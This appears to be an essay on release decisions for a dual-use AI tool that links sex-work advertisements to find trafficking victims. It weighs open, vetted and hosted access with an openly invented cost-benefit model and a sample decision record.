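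Defenders gain from publication if they learn something new, a defense exists, and they can spread it easily. Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because a company can often write a fix within weeks and install it automatically. Flaws in physical locks often don't meet them. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks.

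Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse resembles the locks, because it exploits habits that people can't easily give up, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They argue from examples, so a developer still has to work out whether its own tool is one of those cases. A tool that finds people probably is, because a woman in hiding can't undo what she has already posted.

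They deliberately exclude benefits other than preventing misuse from their account. The main benefit of an investigator tool is solving crimes, so the developer has to add that to the comparison.

They also reject the argument that a release does little harm because someone else will soon publish something similar, or because it adds little to what is already public. A developer should instead ask what it would want everyone in the field to do. This conflicts with the idea of marginal risk, which counts only what one release adds. Suppose 5,000 people want to misuse a certain kind of tool and 6% of them succeed today. If four developers publish slightly better versions, each raising the rate by one percentage point, each developer can call its own 50 added successes small, even though the four releases together add 200.

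A reasonable compromise is to count tools that are already public, since withholding a new one won't remove them, but not tools that a rival might publish later. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also check periodically whether small increases have added up.

### Opening a tool in steps

*Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes tiers of access. Most AI models could stay open. If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to health data. Other researchers could use it in a hosted sandbox. A model would stay closed if no tier made it safe.

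The proposal leaves the thresholds to safety institutes and other experts, and it includes no method for weighing the danger of releasing a model against the harm of withholding it. Such a method matters less for the models the proposal mainly covers, which could help someone make a biological weapon. But the developer of a tool that finds trafficking victims has to estimate both the danger of release and the harm of withholding.

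*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes its own models' weights, describes how a developer could move between such tiers. The developer would start with hosted access and at each step choose "the most open option the evidence supports". One step is hosted fine-tuning, in which customers adapt a model with their own data while the company keeps the weights. A police unit could use this to teach a tool local slang without receiving a copy of the model. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has an interest in recommending it. The company acknowledges that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each step.

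Z.AI, a Chinese developer, took a similar path with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, vetted security partners tested the model before hosted access began. Z.AI then published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

### An invented case

Software that links advertisements by writing style is a good test of these ideas because researchers have already built it. *IDTraffickers* (2023) describes a small language model trained on 87,595 escort advertisements from Backpage, a US site later seized. The researchers used phone numbers to identify which advertisements came from the same advertiser, then masked the numbers so that the model had to rely on the text. For an advertiser with ten other advertisements, nearly nine of the model's top ten results would be correct on average, though it did worse for advertisers with few advertisements.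 *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (Saxena, 2026) extended the approach to photos.

All the training for the 2023 study took 191 hours of computing, so an outsider's main difficulty would be obtaining the data. The researchers planned to share it only with people who signed non-disclosure and data protection agreements. They also advised police not to treat a match as direct evidence.

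Many people who post such advertisements are not trafficking victims, and some are hiding from someone. A man who has kept a woman's old advertisement could use the tool to find one she has posted under a new name in another city.

Suppose a developer has built a better version and has to decide how to release it. This case and all its numbers are invented. The developer can estimate the yearly value of each option as the benefit left after evasion, minus added repurposing, minus insider misuse and leaks:

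net value = B × (1 − e) − w × M × (s₁ − s₀) − w × I

B is the number of victims police would find with the tool and would otherwise miss, and e is the share of those finds lost because traffickers change how they write. M is the number of outsiders who try to misuse the tool. Their success rate is s₁ with the tool and s₀ without it. I is the number of people harmed through insider misuse and leaks. w is the weight given to one person located by an abuser relative to one victim found, and it starts at 1.

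Each agency finds one victim every two years on average. Under open release, 5,000 people try to misuse the tool, and 10% of them succeed instead of 6%. The 5,000 include police officers, so the table doesn't count them again as insiders.

| | Open release | Vetted source access | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies using the tool | 600 | 300 | 40 |
| Victims found before evasion | 300 | 150 | 20 |
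| Share lost to evasion | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Victims found after evasion | 210 | 142.5 | 20 |
| Added repurposing by outsiders | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Insider misuse and leaks | Included above | 10 | 1 |
| Net value | 10 | 132.5 | 19 |

Vetted source access does much better than the other options. Open release finds 67.5 more victims a year than vetted access, but it also lets abusers locate 190 more people, nearly three for each extra victim found.

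Hosted access scores poorly only because it reaches so few agencies. If the benefit and harm per agency stayed the same, it would overtake vetted source access once the developer hosted the tool for 279 agencies. The developer should find out what hosting that many would cost before sharing the source code.

### What would change the ranking

Open release looks better as existing tools improve, because a new tool then adds less to misuse. It overtakes vetted access when:

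210 − 5,000 × (0.10 − s₀) > 132.5

This happens once misusers succeed more than 8.45% of the time without the tool. The real rate may be rising. Lermen and colleagues gave a general-purpose AI agent partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, and by the researchers' own judgment it correctly identified nine. But the scientists had described their published research, which makes them much easier to find than a woman using a false name. To estimate the current rate, the developer would need to test the best public tools on advertisements, with the consent of the people who wrote them.

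Better public tools would help police too, so the new tool would also help them find fewer additional victims. If that benefit fell by half under every option, open release would not overtake vetted access until s₀ reached about 9.1%.

With s₀ at 6%, open release would also be the better option if fewer than about 1,900 people tried to misuse the tool, or if more than 950 agencies used it. Even if no traffickers changed their writing to evade detection, open release would be worth 100, still less than vetted access.

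The comparison depends heavily on the choice of weight. An abuser who locates a woman might kill her or might do nothing, and people will disagree about how to compare that risk with the benefit of finding a trafficking victim.

| Weight on each person located | Open release | Vetted source access | Hosted access | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 160 | 140 | 19.75 | Open release |
| 1 | 10 | 132.5 | 19 | Vetted source access |
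| 5 | −790 | 92.5 | 15 | Vetted source access |
| 15 | −2,790 | −7.5 | 5 | Hosted access |
| 25 | −4,790 | −107.5 | −5 | No release |

Open release is best only if the harm of one person being located through misuse is given less than about 0.36 times the weight of finding one victim. Vetted source access is best for weights between about 0.36 and 13.6, so moderate disagreement about the weight wouldn't change the decision.

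A leak of the whole tool could make vetted source access worse than hosted access. The ten harms under vetted access cover insiders and small leaks, such as an officer who lends a copy to a friend. If the whole tool leaked at the start of the year, outsiders could misuse it as freely as if the developer had published it, but only 300 agencies would benefit. The net value would fall to 105 − 200 − 10 = −105. Vetted source access has a higher net value than hosted access only if the yearly chance of such a leak is below about 48%. With 300 agencies, each agency's yearly chance of leaking the tool would have to be about 0.2% or less. The developer could reduce the damage by giving agencies the code but keeping the archive of advertisements on its own servers.

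### Why to start restricted, and what delay costs

A developer that is unsure about these numbers has a reason to start with a restricted release, even if open release looks slightly better on average. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that misusers already succeed 9.5% of the time, and a 20% chance that they succeed 6% of the time. Open release would be worth 185 a year in the first case and 10 in the second, or 150 on average. Vetted access would be worth 132.5 in both cases, so immediate open release seems better on average.

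If the developer starts with a year of vetted access and measures the rate, it can then publish if the rate is 9.5% and stay restricted if it is 6%. After that year, it can expect 0.8 × 185 + 0.2 × 132.5 = 174.5 a year. Over five years, this approach is worth 132.5 + 4 × 174.5 = 830.5, compared with 750 for publishing at once. If the developer could recall a published tool, publishing first and withdrawing the tool if the study went badly would be better still.

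Each month of the study loses 3.5 on average, because the developer might have been able to publish sooner. Waiting is worthwhile for up to about 35 months. If nobody had the tool in the meantime, each month would instead lose about 11 compared with vetted access, so the developer should give vetted agencies access during the study.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) also recommends starting with a restricted release and withholding the weights until no substantial risks have emerged over a sufficient period. For a tool like this one, a year without problems is weak evidence, because vetted officers' behavior is a poor guide to what stalkers would do with a copy. Waiting therefore helps only if the developer also tests how well people can already find someone without the tool. The developer should set a deadline for that test,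 perhaps six months, so that a temporary restriction doesn't become permanent through neglect.

### Objections to adding up harms and benefits

The inputs are guesses, and an answer like 132.5 can make them look like measurements. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. A developer that refuses to estimate still has to choose, and its choice still depends on guesses. If it publishes this tool and the other inputs are right, it is assuming that fewer than about 1,900 people will try to misuse it. Once the developer states that number, a specialist in stalking can challenge it.

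Estimates also help the developer decide what to study. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that risk models can direct testing to the largest sources of uncertainty. In this example, the number of misusers and their existing success rate deserve more attention than evasion. If the number of misusers could be anywhere from 1,000 to 20,000, the value of open release ranges from 170 to −590, and the developer should report that range instead of the single figure, 10.

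A more serious objection is that the people harmed are not the people helped. The net value of 10 is 210 victims found minus 200 other people located by abusers. The developer couldn't compensate those 200 because it would rarely learn who they were. Risk managers sometimes accept a new risk if they have reduced another by at least as much, but that is much harder to defend when different people bear the two risks.

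The developer should therefore show the two totals separately and shouldn't decide alone how to weigh them, since it may gain money or reputation from a wide release. It could ask groups that represent trafficking survivors, domestic violence survivors and sex workers. Toh and Jain would go further and have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, define the levels of access and oversee them. Most such institutes know more about AI models than about stalking, so they would need advice from the same groups.

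Some people would reject the calculation because they think it is wrong to expose a woman to her abuser, however many other people the tool helps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that harms to rights are hard to quantify, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole system unacceptable. A developer can respect such limits by ruling out options that violate them before comparing the rest.

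A limit that forbids any release that leads to harm would exclude even hosted access, which in this case harms one person a year and finds 20 victims. A more workable limit would forbid giving people the means to search for a private person without a legitimate case. That would exclude open release even if misusers already succeeded 9.9% of the time. Whether that exclusion is right depends on whether a developer wrongs someone by giving her abuser help he could easily have found elsewhere. Under the formula, that help does almost no harm, but someone who believes in strict rights could disagree.

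### The decision record

The developer should write down its reasons before the release. Otherwise, if something goes wrong, it will be hard to tell whether the developer was careless or took a risk that was reasonable at the time. Saxena offers a questionnaire for developers of writing-style tools that covers trade-offs such as accuracy against privacy, and the developer could include its answers in the record. The main entries for the invented case might look like this.

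| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Options compared | Open release, vetted source access, hosted access, no release |
| Main estimates, with ranges | 5,000 misusers (1,000 to 20,000); 6% existing success (4% to 9%) |
| Basis for each estimate | Success rates from a test with volunteers; number of misusers a guess |
| People helped and harmed | 142.5 victims found and 10 people harmed a year |
| Weight, and who chose it | One to one; a panel including survivors of trafficking and domestic violence |
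| Limits set in advance | No searches without an open case |
| Decision | Vetted source access, with the archive on the developer's servers |
| Objections | One panel member wanted hosted access because of the risk of a leak |
| What nobody checked | Accuracy on advertisements in languages other than English |
| Review | A named person, in six months |

The facts may change before the review date, so a date alone isn't enough. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change to a model's training data, training methods, design, ability to use other software, or form of release. If the developer added photo matching, for example, it would need a new estimate, since a photo might identify a woman whose writing did not. The record should also list outside events that would reopen the decision.

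| Event | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| Volunteers using public tools succeed more than 8.45% of the time | Whether to publish, unless a limit set in advance forbids it |
| The developer learns of more than ten people harmed in a year | Which agencies keep access, and whether to move to hosting |
| Evasion rises well above 5% | Whether the tool has leaked or needs retraining |
| The developer can host the tool for about 280 agencies | Whether to stop sharing source code |
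| A court or new law restricts this kind of search | Whether police may use the tool at all |
| Someone posts the full tool online | Whether restriction still protects anyone |

After a full leak, restricting the official version no longer prevents much misuse if anyone can easily find the leaked copy, and it still keeps the tool from 300 agencies that could find about 105 more victims a year. If the copy is hard to find or lacks the archive, restriction may still stop most stalkers. The developer should therefore check how easily an ordinary person could get the leaked tool working before it decides to publish.
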